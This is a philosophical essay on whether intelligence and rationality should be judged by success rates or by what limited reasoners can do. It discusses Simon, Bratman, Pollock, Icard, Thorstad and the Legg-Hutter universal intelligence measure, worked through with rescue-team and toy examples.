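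Agents can try to win but cannot guarantee it, so the slogan fails if "winning" means success in a single case. Suppose a million people each pay $10 for a lottery ticket and one of them wins $5 million. The richest person in town will probably be someone who bought a ticket, but buyers lose $5 each on average. "Systematized" has to exclude the lottery winner, so it has to refer to how well a method does across many cases.

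Success in life is a weak measure of how well someone reasons, because it also depends on inheritance, health, upbringing and the capacity for hard work. Yudkowsky's rule about envy allows for this, since it permits people to envy someone's genes but not someone's mere choices. A poor person who decides well may never become as rich as a wealthy person who decides badly, so a fair test would have to start them off with the same money.

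However, a failed trading firm can always blame bad luck and insist that its expected returns were excellent. One disappointing year does not refute this, but a long record might, because people who judge probabilities well have bad luck only about as often as they expect to. Suppose Team 1 searches twenty valleys, estimating a 30% chance of finding someone in each, and never finds anybody. If its estimates were right, the chance of this would be about 1 in 1,250. It would be far more plausible that the team was bad at estimating or bad at searching.

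Poor preparation can look like bad luck even in a single case. If a search fails because the team's radio goes dead, the team may have done its best from that moment on. But if nobody had charged the batteries the night before, the failure was easily avoidable. Whether the team did the best it could therefore depends on the point from which we judge its choices, much as the best plan in Newcomb's problem depends on whether one makes it before or after the prediction. Agents partly determine their own resources, so we will excuse far too much if we use a resource-bounded account that takes the resources available at the last minute as given.

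### When there is no record to learn from

People can't learn from a mistake that kills them. In the forum post *Winning is Hard*, whpearson imagines a diner choosing between oysters and fugu. Shellfish has made the diner ill before, and the diner has never heard of fugu, a fish that can be deadly if prepared badly. On this information, fugu looks like the better choice. The diner orders it and dies, though the oysters would have been safe.

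Several readers replied that this was not a failure of rationality, because making good use of what one knows should bring good results over many similar choices between a suspect dish and an unknown one. Whpearson answered that it was still a failure, whether or not it was one of rationality. The post suggests that people mostly avoid such deaths thanks to information they did not work out for themselves, such as an inborn dislike of bitter tastes or a culture's food taboos.

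The readers' reply is sound for one meal, but it needs care when applied to a lifetime of meals. If 1 in 100 unfamiliar dishes is deadly, trying one is nearly always harmless, but only about 37% of people who tried 100 of them would survive. Every survivor could truthfully report that the method had always worked for them. A fair judgment of the method has to include the people who died, and has to measure survival over a lifetime instead of a single meal.

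Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, raise a broader objection. They work on AI safety and want to know, for instance, whether a given intervention on an advanced AI system would lead to a catastrophe. Nobody has observed such outcomes, only proxies for them, and some mistakes would be permanent. Theorems show that an agent who keeps using whatever has worked best will eventually do about as well as possible, but the theorems assume the agent can always try again.

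A method's past success elsewhere supports using it now only if the causes of that success are still at work. Gut feeling, for example, is a fairly good guide to other people's characters but a bad one to share prices. Deciding which past cases resemble the present one requires a view about those causes, and Clifton and DiGiovanni argue that a track record cannot be the only support for that view, since the record would need the same kind of support. Requiring only that a method avoid choices certain to turn out worse than an alternative also helps little, because a very wide range of beliefs and methods meets that requirement. Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that reasoners also need principles that do not rest on results, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses.

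This objection is stronger against winning as a guide than against winning as a standard. One method could prevent more catastrophes than another even if nobody can find out which. But an observer who cannot estimate success rates cannot use them to judge an agent's intelligence either, and has to look at how the agent used the evidence it had.

### Winning under a time limit

So far the tests have assumed agents with unlimited time and brainpower. Greene also describes tests in which the experimenter fixes a set of problems, the agent's cognitive abilities and a time limit. One method is better than another if it has higher average success under those conditions.

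A time limit can reverse which of two reasoning methods succeeds more often. Suppose that rescue teams often have three hours to choose one of two valleys and search it for a hiker. A full three-hour search has a 30% chance of success in one valley and a 10% chance in the other, and these chances shrink in proportion to any search time lost. A careful method of reading the maps always identifies the better valley but takes two hours, so the team finds the hiker 10% of the time. A quick method identifies the better valley only four times out of five but takes 18 minutes, so the team finds the hiker about 23% of the time. If planning took no time, the careful method would succeed more often, by 30% to 26%.

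A success-based account of this kind is very close to a resource-bounded one. It compares methods with each other rather than with a fixed standard, so a team that uses the quick method gets full credit even though it fails more than three times out of four. The two accounts can still differ on agents with different budgets. Greene's test holds abilities fixed, so it cannot rank a team with a helicopter above a team on foot. Someone who thinks a faster brain makes its owner more intelligent will want to let abilities vary, and Newcomb's problem is no argument against doing so, since one-boxers and two-boxers need not differ in ability.

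Greene's test is also of little use for judging single acts. An act has the same results however the agent arrived at it, so time limits on thinking affect the ranking of methods but not of acts. A team using the quick method goes to the worse valley one time in five. When it does, it can still meet the standard of a resource-bounded account that applies to whole programs instead of acts. If the account instead compares each act with the best feasible option, the verdict depends on whether setting out for the better valley straight away was ever feasible, given that the team could not have been sure which valley that was without spending two of its three hours on the maps.

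## Philosophical theories that set the standard by the reasoner's limits

A success-based account can allow for limited time by comparing methods under the same deadline. Other theories set the standard by what an agent ought to do with a given amount of time, information and computing power. Most of these are theories of rationality, but rationality is closely linked to intelligence. In *Planning Agents*, the philosopher John Pollock describes rational agents as those that act on the world in an intelligent fashion.

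### From the right choice to a sensible process

Traditional economic theory assumed a chooser who knows nearly all the relevant facts, has consistent preferences and can calculate which option ranks highest. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Herbert Simon (1955) proposed replacing this chooser with one who has the knowledge and computing power of a real organism. Two decades later, in *From substantive to procedural rationality*, he named the two ideas of rationality that this change had separated, substantive and procedural.

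Behaviour is substantively rational if it suits the agent's goals under the conditions the agent faces. Simon's example is finding the cheapest diet that meets fixed nutritional requirements. Given that goal, the prices and nutritional contents of the available foods determine the answer, and nothing else about the chooser matters. Behaviour is procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation, which depends on how the person looks for the diet. A person who guesses the cheapest diet has made the substantively rational choice without a rational procedure. Someone who uses a good method but stops at a diet costing 2% more has been procedurally rational, even though the choice is not substantively rational.

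Under uncertainty, a choice can be substantively rational without being procedurally rational, or the reverse. Simon says that a producer's substantively rational output is the one that suits the eventual market price, which the producer cannot know in advance. By that standard, Team 2 made the substantively rational choice in the rescue case because the hiker was in valley B, although Team 1 had the better procedure.

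Simon's main argument for the change concerns problems whose best answer takes too much computation to find. For example, a travelling salesman wants the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10^16 possible trips, and a computer checking a billion a second would need nearly two years. Simon sees no point in prescribing the best trip if no procedure finds it with an acceptable amount of work, and would instead recommend efficient ways of finding good trips. Programmers have since found exact solutions for tens of thousands of cities by methods that avoid checking every trip, so what counts as a sensible procedure depends partly on which procedures people have invented.

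### Satisficing

Simon's best-known procedure is satisficing. The agent sets an aspiration level, which divides satisfactory outcomes from unsatisfactory ones. It then examines options one at a time and takes the first whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. For example, a chess player who sees a way to force checkmate plays it without looking for another. Simon tried a search of this kind on two middle-game positions. Eight moves by each side allow roughly 10^24 continuations, but he needed to examine fewer than 100 in each position.

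One objection is that someone selling a house for $16,000 would prefer $25,000, even if both prices are satisfactory. Simon replies that the seller may never have both offers at once, because offers often arrive one by one and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next.

Simon also works out the best acceptance price for a seller who knows how likely each offer is. It equals the average price the seller can expect after refusing today's offers and choosing well from then on. Suppose the house must be sold within three days, and each day brings one offer of $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, all equally likely. On the third day the seller has to accept any offer, which averages $15,000. On the second day the seller should refuse anything below $15,000, which brings $16,000 on average. On the first day the seller should hold out for at least $16,000.

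A falling acceptance price can therefore be the best policy rather than a sign of weakening resolve. But calculating that policy requires the probabilities of all future offers, which sellers seldom know. Simon's ordinary seller starts with a high price, watches the offers, and adjusts the price until an acceptable offer arrives, "without ever making probability calculations".

When no option meets the aspiration level, the agent can lower the level, which Simon expects to happen as satisfactory options prove hard to find, or look for options it had not considered. More persistent agents rely more on further search. Simon says an agent could calculate the ideal degree of persistence if it knew what resources it would need to find new options, but that agents generally don't know this.

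Satisficing still tests for success, because an option passes only if its results are good enough. Under Simon's strict rule, no search in the rescue case would pass, since either valley may be empty. A team could instead apply the rule to chances of success. If it first required a 50% chance and then lowered the requirement to 25%, it would choose valley A. But if it lowered the requirement straight to 10% and happened to consider valley B first, it would choose B, although it could have found that A was better by comparing two numbers. Simon recognises that the method works only if the agent sets the required level "reasonably".

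### Plans that save thought

Satisficing shortens each search for an option. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, describe an agent that also searches less often. They want to keep the agent from reaching a conclusion about a situation that changed while it was thinking. (Martha Pollack, a computer scientist, is a different person from John Pollock.)

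In their solution, plans both guide action and limit what the agent has to think about. Someone who has decided to buy a book at the bookstore can stop weighing everything else she might do that afternoon. She has definite questions to answer, such as which route to take, and can ignore any option that would keep her from the shop. She can also leave details open, such as which credit card to use.

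In the proposed design, one component generates ways of completing existing plans, and another generates options when the surroundings change. A compatibility filter then removes options that clash with what the agent already intends, and the rest go to deliberation. An override runs alongside the filter and checks for certain kinds of problem or opportunity. If a clashing option meets one of its conditions, the agent reopens the old plan and weighs it against the new option. The filter has to use much less computation than deliberation, even if it makes some mistakes, because otherwise it saves no effort.

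Bratman and colleagues illustrate the design with Rosie, a robot that sets out to repair a computer terminal by replacing its picture tube. They describe six things that might happen when Rosie arrives.

| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is off | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes, it saves a tube |
| The old tube is repairable | Reconsiders and repairs it | No, the small gain is worth less than the time spent deciding |
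| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders and replaces it anyway | No, the thinking changes nothing |
| There is a spare tube, worse than Rosie's | Keeps to the plan | Yes |
| There is a slightly better spare, and comparing them is easy | Keeps to the plan | No, Rosie misses a cheap improvement |
| There is a slightly better spare, but comparing them would disrupt important work | Keeps to the plan | Yes, the comparison would cost more than it gained |

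In the last case, Rosie installs the inferior tube but would have chosen the better one after thinking about it. Bratman and colleagues say Rosie shouldn't be criticized for this, because thinking about it and then installing the better tube would have been worse overall.

Skipping the easy comparison is harder to defend, since Rosie would have done better to make it. Yet the policy that led to the mistake may be sound. Suppose Rosie comes across a spare tube on 100 visits, and comparing tubes takes five minutes. On ten of those visits, the spare would save 20 minutes of later work. Comparing every time takes 500 minutes and saves 200. Never comparing is the better of these two policies, even though it loses a net 15 minutes on each of the ten visits.

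A more sensitive override would catch more of these missed opportunities but would also cause more useless deliberation. No design avoids both. As Bratman and colleagues point out, an agent that reconsidered only when this would lead to a worthwhile change might as well switch to the new option without deliberating. (Researchers later tested agents with different settings in a simulated world called Tileworld.)

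This resource-bounded account of single acts depends on a success-based account of policies. Rosie's act is defensible because it follows from a policy that does well over many visits when the effort of thinking is counted. If the policy did badly over those visits, saving thought would not make the act defensible.

### Giving up on the best

In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak requires an agent to carry out some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that seem appropriate given its beliefs and desires, and to draw some of the sound conclusions available to it. Thomas Icard, in *Resource Rationality* (2023), groups this with other attempts to lower the standard so that limited agents have some hope of meeting it, and quotes Cherniak's motto: "Moderation in all things, including rationality".

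Full consistency is too much to ask. Checking 100 independent beliefs against each other with a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false, takes about 10^30 lines. At a billion lines a second, that would take roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe. Cherniak's standard doesn't require the best, so it also avoids the problem that almost anyone could do slightly better by thinking a little more. Its weakness is that the word "some" doesn't specify how much an agent can neglect. The standard sets only a minimum and does not rank the agents who exceed it.

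Pollock (2006), in *Against Optimality*, objects more fundamentally to the search for the best plan. In ordinary decision theory, an option is acceptable if no alternative has higher expected utility. Pollock argues that this rule fails for plans because one can nearly always improve a plan by adding to it. Suppose an office robot has to deliver a document to either of two offices. Delivery to Office 1 is worth 10 points, delivery to Office 2 is worth 9, and recharging the battery is worth 5. Then "Office 2, then recharge" is worth 14, which beats "Office 1" alone. "Office 1, then recharge" beats that with 15, but adding another errand to the Office 2 plan can put it ahead again. If the robot can adopt only a plan that no rival beats, it may never adopt one.

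Pollock argues that forbidding the addition of unrelated errands to a plan can rule out the better plan. In his example, a one-ton truck has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver. It could carry both at once and risk damaging its springs, but it is better to make two trips, and that plan combines two separate errands.

Another solution is to compare only plans that cover everything the agent will do for the rest of its existence, since nobody can add to those. But no realistic agent could find the best one. An agent that noticed only 300 yes-or-no features of its surroundings would have to plan for 2^300 situations, or about 10^90, which is more than the number of elementary particles in the universe, which Pollock puts at 10^78.

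People can still solve some problems that look enormous when described this way. Pollock imagines a table with 300 blocks, each with its own button. Pressing a button costs $2 and sends a robot arm to pick up the block, which is worth $100. Each block has an even chance of being greasy, and the arm always lifts a clean block but lifts a greasy one only one time in ten. The player gets 300 presses and can pay $1 between presses to look at the table. Everyone Pollock asked quickly saw that the best plan is to press each button once and never look. A first press earns $53 on average, while a second press for a block left on the table earns only $8. A plan for every state of knowledge the player might reach would need about 10^744 entries, but people never consider most of those states.

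Pollock instead proposes that the agent merge all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out into a "master plan", and that it adopt a new plan if doing so makes the master plan better. In *Thinking about Acting*, he says the aim is to find good master plans and improve them as better ones come along. He also replaces the question of what an ideal agent would do with "What should I do given that I am who I am".

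Pollock accepts that an optimal plan may exist in small, closed problems such as the rescue case. "The best feasible option" has a clear meaning when there are two valleys and one afternoon, but not when it covers everything a person might plan in a year. This is a problem for any resource-bounded account that measures agents by their distance from the best plan.

### Judging programs and inquiries

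Icard avoids much of this problem by judging programs instead of plans. A program here is any procedure that turns what an agent perceives into what it does. Its value is

V(π) = U(π) − C(π)

where π is the program, U(π) is how well the agent does at its task on average, and C(π) is the cost of the resources the program uses. Icard calls a program resource rational to the extent that its value is high, compared with others in a set of programs that the agent could run.

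In the previous section's map example, studying the maps lowers the team's chance of success by 20 percentage points with the careful method and 2.6 with the quick one. That loss is the cost of each method. We can also leave out a separate cost term, list only the methods a team can complete in three hours, and compare their results. Icard finds this sufficient when the list covers all the relevant uses of the resource. Costs are more useful when the same resource, such as time or energy, has too many other uses to list.

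This approach treats satisficing as a special case in which all programs that reach the aspiration level are equally good. Icard quotes the economists Baumol and Quandt, who called it "constrained maximization with only constraints and no maximization". Simon knew that one could describe his methods as optimisation that penalises computing, but he thought this missed the point, which was to devise workable procedures for making reasonable choices.

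A familiar objection to optimising under limits is that it leads to a regress. If an agent has to work out the best use of its thinking time before it starts thinking, that calculation also takes time, and so does deciding how long to spend on it. Icard replies that the formula is a standard for an outside observer to apply. The agent need not calculate V or even try to maximise it, and may do best by not deliberating at all. This avoids the regress, but the formula by itself then gives the agent little guidance.

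In *Inquiry Under Bounds*, David Thorstad (2024) applies similar ideas to inquiry, the process of gathering and assessing evidence. In *Inquiry under bounds (Part 3)*, a post about the book, Thorstad starts from the view that the right act is the best one available, the one that promotes the most value. Inquiring is an act like any other, so stopping early can be right. Thorstad judges what is best relative to a body of evidence, and adds that a rational agent must respond to the reasons that make the act right.

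This last condition separates Thorstad from Icard. Thorstad could not call a choice made on a whim rational, even if it happened to pick valley A. Icard would judge choosing on a whim by its average results and the resources it uses, and would not require the team to have reasons in mind.

According to *Inquiry under bounds (Part 4)*, a theory of bounded rationality should explain how to trade off limited resources, and why it is better to think quickly about minor matters and slowly about important ones. Thorstad also uses the theory to defend people against charges of irrationality. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* gives the example of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an initial figure when estimating. Anchoring can be rational for someone with little information and few chances to get more.

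### Do limits justify a choice or only excuse it?

A critic can accept all of this as good advice and still deny that it changes which choice is right. On this view, Team 1 had an excellent excuse for searching valley A but still searched the wrong place.

The usual reply, that "ought implies can", explains why Team 1 had no duty to search the region it couldn't reach, but not why it was right to ignore valley B, which it could have searched as easily as A. Likewise, a chess player who overlooks a forced win was able to move the right piece to the right square. Defenders of resource-bounded accounts therefore need a stronger sense of "can", in which the agent must be able to find the option and recognise it as the one to choose.

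Critics can reject this stronger sense. Icard, who is sympathetic to resource-bounded accounts, acknowledges that a player with a winning strategy has a decisive reason to use it, even if nobody knows what it is. Sometimes it takes a lot of work to discover what one ought to do. Icard claims only that some of the most interesting requirements of rationality imply "can". Feldman and Conee's examples of standards that most people cannot meet also support the critics.

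A better reply comes from a case that *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026) uses to study the word "ought". Ten miners are together in one of two shafts, with equal probability, and water is about to flood both. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one saves nobody, and blocking neither saves nine for certain. On the evidence, blocking either shaft saves five on average, so the rescuer ought to block neither. Yet the rescuer knows that blocking neither is not in fact the best option, because blocking one of the shafts would save everyone. It would be odd to say that a rescuer who blocks neither needs an excuse.

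Some philosophers still reserve "ought" for what is best given all the facts, known or unknown. But they need another word for the choice the rescuer should make, and that choice is the standard for judging how well the rescuer reasoned.

The miners case shows only that missing information can change what one ought to do. Showing the same for limited computing power is harder, because in chess or mathematics the agent already has all the information needed. The statistician Leonard Savage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on bounded rationality, considered someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. Standard theory requires that person to calculate the digit, but Savage thought this wasteful if the calculation cost more than the prize. If a correct answer wins $10 and the calculation costs $50, guessing earns $1 on average, while calculating loses $40. The person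 who guesses has therefore made the better decision, rather than an excusable mistake.

The millionth digit of π, counting the initial 3, is 5, so a program that just prints "5" gives the correct answer with almost no computation. If the standard were the best feasible program for this one question, a lucky guess would meet it, just as Team 2 meets the standard of success in a single case. To avoid this, we have to judge a program over many questions of the same kind, on which always printing "5" would do no better than chance. A resource-bounded account therefore needs a defined set of cases as much as a success rate does.

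Even a critic who cares only about outcomes has reason to count thinking time when comparing methods, because time spent choosing a valley reduces the chance of finding the hiker. The critic might reply that rationality, like arithmetic, has a single standard, and that only the advice should vary with ability. The Stanford entry points out that children and adults need different arithmetic teaching, although the same axioms set the standard for both. But choosing differs from arithmetic in this respect, since the time a child takes over a sum doesn't change the answer.

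### Which limits count?

The second objection is that almost anything can restrict an agent. Suppose three teams choose between valleys A and B by tossing a coin, and so find the hiker 20% of the time, although a witness report favours A. The first team has the report but is too lazy to read it. The second never received it. The third has to translate it with a computer that is too slow to finish in time. If laziness, ignorance and slow hardware all count as limits, all three teams chose as well as their limits allowed.

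Simon starts from the idea that some limits lie inside the agent. An animal's top speed restricts its options just as a river does, and its computing capacity may too. Anyone modelling choice must therefore specify what the agent controls and what it must take as fixed. By this test, the first team has no defence, because it could have read the report. The third team has a defence, at least on the day. The second team's defence depends on whether it had a reason and a way to ask for a report.

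The result of the test depends on when it is applied. The third team, for example, might have bought a faster computer last year. Simon treats how to act within one's limits and how to extend them as separate questions, which helps only if both are asked. A team that never improves its equipment may act well on each rescue and still manage its affairs badly.

Counting mental effort as a cost can also excuse laziness. *Inquiry under bounds (Part 1)* includes the costs of using one's mental abilities among a person's internal limits, and Icard mentions willpower among the costs that researchers have modeled. If reading is unpleasant enough, tossing a coin may be the best program by the first team's standard. Two things make this harder to abuse. Researchers who measure costs in units such as minutes usually fix one exchange rate between cost and value for all programs, so they cannot adjust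 it to excuse each choice. The observer can also decide what counts as doing well, and if the hiker's life counts, the effort of reading a page hardly matters.

Someone still has to choose the set of programs the agent could have run. An agent that tosses coins is perfect if the set contains only coin-tossing, but almost every agent fails if it contains every program that any computer could run. Icard accepts that the verdict depends on how the theorist describes the agent's situation, and calls this a potential hazard in explaining how people think.

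The difficulty is greater when judging intelligence, because the limits, such as a slow brain, may be part of what one wants to measure. It makes sense to set aside the speed of the third team's computer when deciding whether to blame that team, but not when choosing between that team and a faster one for the next rescue.

### When every feasible option is poor

Thorstad's view is the simplest to apply to Team 1. If searching valley A was the best option on the evidence, the team was right to search there, however low the odds of success. Because a life was at stake, the team also had reason to think more carefully than if it had been looking for a lost rucksack.

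When there is only one plan, Pollock compares it with doing nothing. A 30% chance of finding the hiker is better than no chance, so the team should go unless the danger to the searchers outweighs it. Bratman and colleagues say an agent should drop a plan it no longer believes it can carry out and look for another means to the same end, but they set no minimum chance of success for the replacement. Cherniak's minimum standard of rationality applies to an agent's conduct in general, so one hopeless afternoon of searching hardly affects whether the agent meets it.

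Icard's definition is less clear on this point. If a program is resource rational "to the extent that" its value is high, then Team 4, with its helicopter, scores higher than Team 1. Team 1 counts as fully resource rational only if we compare its score with the highest score a team on foot could get. Icard's remark that these judgments concern the best an agent can do within its constraints suggests the second reading.

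When no option meets its aspiration level, Simon's satisficer can lower that level or look for more options. Simon once asked friends and students to choose among risky options, one of which could bring either a large profit or ruin. They were very reluctant to choose any of them and tried to invent safer alternatives.

Whether Team 1 should do the same depends on how much time it would take to search for alternatives. Suppose half an hour of phone calls, a sixth of the team's time, might reveal whether the hiker is in A, in B or out of reach. If the team learned nothing from the calls, its chance of success in valley A would fall from 30% to 25%. If it learned the hiker's location, its overall chance would be about 33%, because it could search whichever valley was right. The calls are worth making only if they have more than a 60% chance of producing the answer.

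## Formal definitions that score success

Several mathematical definitions of intelligence start from the results an agent gets. Some leave out the agent's limits, and others include them by dividing success by the resources the agent used.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a measure of intelligence that would apply to people, animals and any kind of machine. In *Universal Intelligence*, they condensed many expert definitions into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then turned that statement into a formula.

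In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. The guess is the action, the coins are the observation, and the player gets $1 for a correct guess and nothing otherwise. If the coins are fair, the player does best by guessing one head every time, which is right half the time.

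An agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that picks the next action (or gives each action a probability) after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- μ is an environment, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward after any such history.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
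- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed general-purpose computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ(π) is the agent's score.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, although a more complicated formula also fits the four numbers and gives 58. Under these weights, agents that expect simple patterns do well on average.

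Intelligent agents do not always do well in a single case. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". The player gets the note after a "Yes" and loses it after a "No". By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player will have settled on "Yes", but the questioner shoots anyone who says "Yes" to that note. A dim player who has not noticed the pattern might say "No" and survive. Legg and Hutter call "Yes" the most intelligent choice, though not the most successful one. Their formula can give the same ranking, because a game that always pays for "Yes" takes a shorter program than one with a special rule for round 13, so it gets more weight.

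### A toy case

Suppose there are only three environments, with the made-up complexities below. Real programs would be much longer. The generalist learns simple patterns but cannot play chess, while the specialist plays perfect chess and does little else. The last row is a fourth environment, to be added later.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Generalist's expected reward | Specialist's expected reward |
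|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same button always pays | 1 | 1/2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Two buttons pay alternately | 2 | 1/4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Chess | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 1 |
| Added later: only 100 correct coin calls in a row pay | 3 | 1/8 | about 0 | about 0 |

With the first three environments, the scores are:

- Generalist: 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.6 × 1/4 + 0 × 1/8 = 0.55
- Specialist: 0.3 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 1/4 + 1 × 1/8 = 0.35

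An unweighted average would put the specialist ahead, 0.53 to 0.47, so the ranking depends on the weights. Legg and Hutter expect the chess computer Deep Blue to score very low for the same reason as the specialist.

No agent can do well in the fourth environment, because nobody can predict 100 fair coin tosses except by extraordinary luck. The environment adds almost nothing to either agent's sum, but it raises the highest conceivable total from 7/8 to 1. As a share of that total, the generalist's score falls from 63% to 55% and the specialist's from 40% to 35%. The generalist stays ahead because both scores fall by the same proportion. If a very good agent could collect a tenth of the reward there, its score would rise by only 0.0125, which could change the order of two agents only if they were nearly tied.

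*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes two extreme environments, one that never gives any reward and one that always gives the maximum reward. Both are computable, so E includes an environment where every agent fails and one where every agent succeeds.

Unavoidable failure therefore does not count against an agent in comparisons with others. Team 1 could not reach the hiker in 60% of cases, but neither could any other team on foot. Doing well with a small brain, however, does not raise an agent's score. Legg and Hutter deliberately leave computing resources out of the definition. They would not care how absurdly large Block's lookup table was if it earned high rewards across a wide range of environments.

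The formula also doesn't account for how long an agent thinks. The agent and the environment take turns, and the environment doesn't change until the agent acts, so a slow thinker gets the same score as a fast one that chooses the same actions. Team 3's mistake, comparing maps until the time ran out, can occur only if we build a clock into the environment and treat "keep comparing" as an action.

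Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating the score by testing agents on a large sample of randomly generated environments. AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score, but no computer could run it. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far, weights them as the formula does, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward.

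### Who sets the weights?

An environment's complexity depends on the reference machine. If the machine has a built-in instruction for chess, chess might take only 1 bit, the single button 2 bits, and the alternating buttons 3 bits. The specialist would now score 0.61 and the generalist 0.28, although neither agent has changed.

Any general-purpose computer can run programs written for another if it has a translator, so switching machines changes an environment's complexity by at most the length of a translator. Each bit of complexity changes the environment's weight by a factor of two, so a 20-bit translator can change the relative weights of environments by a factor of about a million.

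Leike and Hutter show how much damage this can do. If a program uses such weights only to predict a sequence, a bad reference machine causes a limited number of extra mistakes, because the program sees the right answer each time and can correct itself. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Suppose its weights strongly favour an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing, but cuts off all reward forever if it does anything else. The agent will do nothing as long as it expects some reward for that, so it will never find out that acting would not have cut off its reward.

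Leike and Hutter prove that any policy a computer can follow, including doing nothing, can score as close to the maximum as one likes with a suitable choice of reference machine. For any version of AIXI, there is also a reference machine on which it scores close to 0 while other agents score close to 1. They conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

Legg and Hutter had already conceded that changing the machine could change the ranking, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. One way to enforce simplicity is to require a short translator between the chosen machine and some standard one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects that this only moves the problem, since someone still has to choose the standard machine. A machine with a short translator can also be very biased.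 For example, a machine's weights can make an agent stick to a favoured policy unless it expects less than 0.001 of the possible reward. By Leike and Hutter's bound, such a machine needs a translator of only 10 bits to run the unbiased machine's programs.

One way to compare policies without weighting environments is to call a policy defective only if another does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that no policy is defective by this definition. Wherever a rival would do better by acting differently, another environment rewards the original policy at exactly that point and punishes the rival.

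These results rule out a single objective score, but they are less damaging to the general idea of measuring intelligence by success in many environments. Any success rate depends on a defined set of cases, and the weights play the same role here. Someone could defend weights chosen to match the problems that people or machines actually face, though the measure would no longer be universal.

### Environments with traps

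In some environments, a single mistake can do permanent damage. Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which the first action decides whether the agent gets full reward forever or none. The agent has no information when it chooses. If this environment has a weight of 0.999, every agent that always makes the same first choice scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, and the difference is pure luck.

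A defender of the formula can reply that the same environment with the two actions swapped is about equally complex. Each of these agents succeeds in one environment and fails in the other, so if the two have equal weights, the pair adds the same amount to every agent's score. Traps that punish exploration are harder to deal with. Suppose an agent is earning half the possible reward and sees an unfamiliar lever, which might double its reward or end it. Whether pulling it is intelligent depends on how common each kind of lever is, and so again on the weights.

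Requiring only that an agent eventually do as well as possible from wherever it has ended up doesn't help either. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent can meet this standard by walking into a trap, where the best available policy may be easy to find but almost worthless. This resembles the case of the rescue team that had not charged its radio. An agent that is sure to meet the standard also has to explore so much that it takes actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

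### The billion-dollar objection

The forum post *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources* objects that a billion dollars would vastly increase a person's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments without necessarily making them more intelligent. The same goes for powerful friends, good looks and physical strength.

A commenter replied that the money is part of the state of the world, not of the agent. In the formula, an agent is only a way of choosing actions. If an environment contains a billion dollars, every agent we test there has the same billion. By this reasoning, Team 4's helicopter belongs to its environment and does not make the team more intelligent than Team 1.

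The post's author then asked about charisma and strength, which seem to belong to the person. The commenter granted that a learning program might have built-in social skills but said that calling a program physically strong makes no sense. The author accepted that the definition may work with these background assumptions, but noted that the one-sentence version does not state them.

I think the reply succeeds for the formula and the objection succeeds against the sentence. But the formula's line between agent and world is artificial for people, whose brains are as physical as their muscles. The post suggests another line. Intelligence would cover whatever helps an agent to choose or develop plans as well as to carry them out, whereas money and strength mainly help with carrying them out. A faster brain would then count towards intelligence and a helicopter would not. (Money can also buy lessons,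 of course, and these may improve a person's plans.)

### Success relative to the best achievable

Another way to allow for hopeless tasks is to compare an agent's chance of success with the best chance that any agent could have had. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use such a comparison to define a competent agent. For every goal in a given set, the agent must satisfy

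P(success | agent) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(success | best possible policy)

Here δ is a number from 0 to 1 that limits how far the agent may fall short of the best possible result, as a proportion of that result. If δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 27% of the time when the best possible policy succeeds 30% of the time, and at least 81% of the time when the best policy succeeds 90% of the time.

The set includes every goal up to a certain depth n, the number of sub-goals an agent has to achieve one after another. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or alert an engineer. The repair requires a fixed sequence of steps, each with the right result. Suppose the repair works 30% of the time, looking for an engineer works 12% of the time, and the robot only has time to try one. A robot that always looks for an engineer succeeds 40% as often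 as the best possible robot, so it meets the definition only if δ is at least 0.6.

In the rescue case, searching valley A is the best possible policy, so Team 1 meets the standard even when δ is 0. Choosing on a whim finds the hiker 20% of the time and meets the standard only if δ is at least 1/3. Always searching B requires a δ of at least 2/3. Team 3's endless map reading requires a δ of 1, at which every policy meets the standard.

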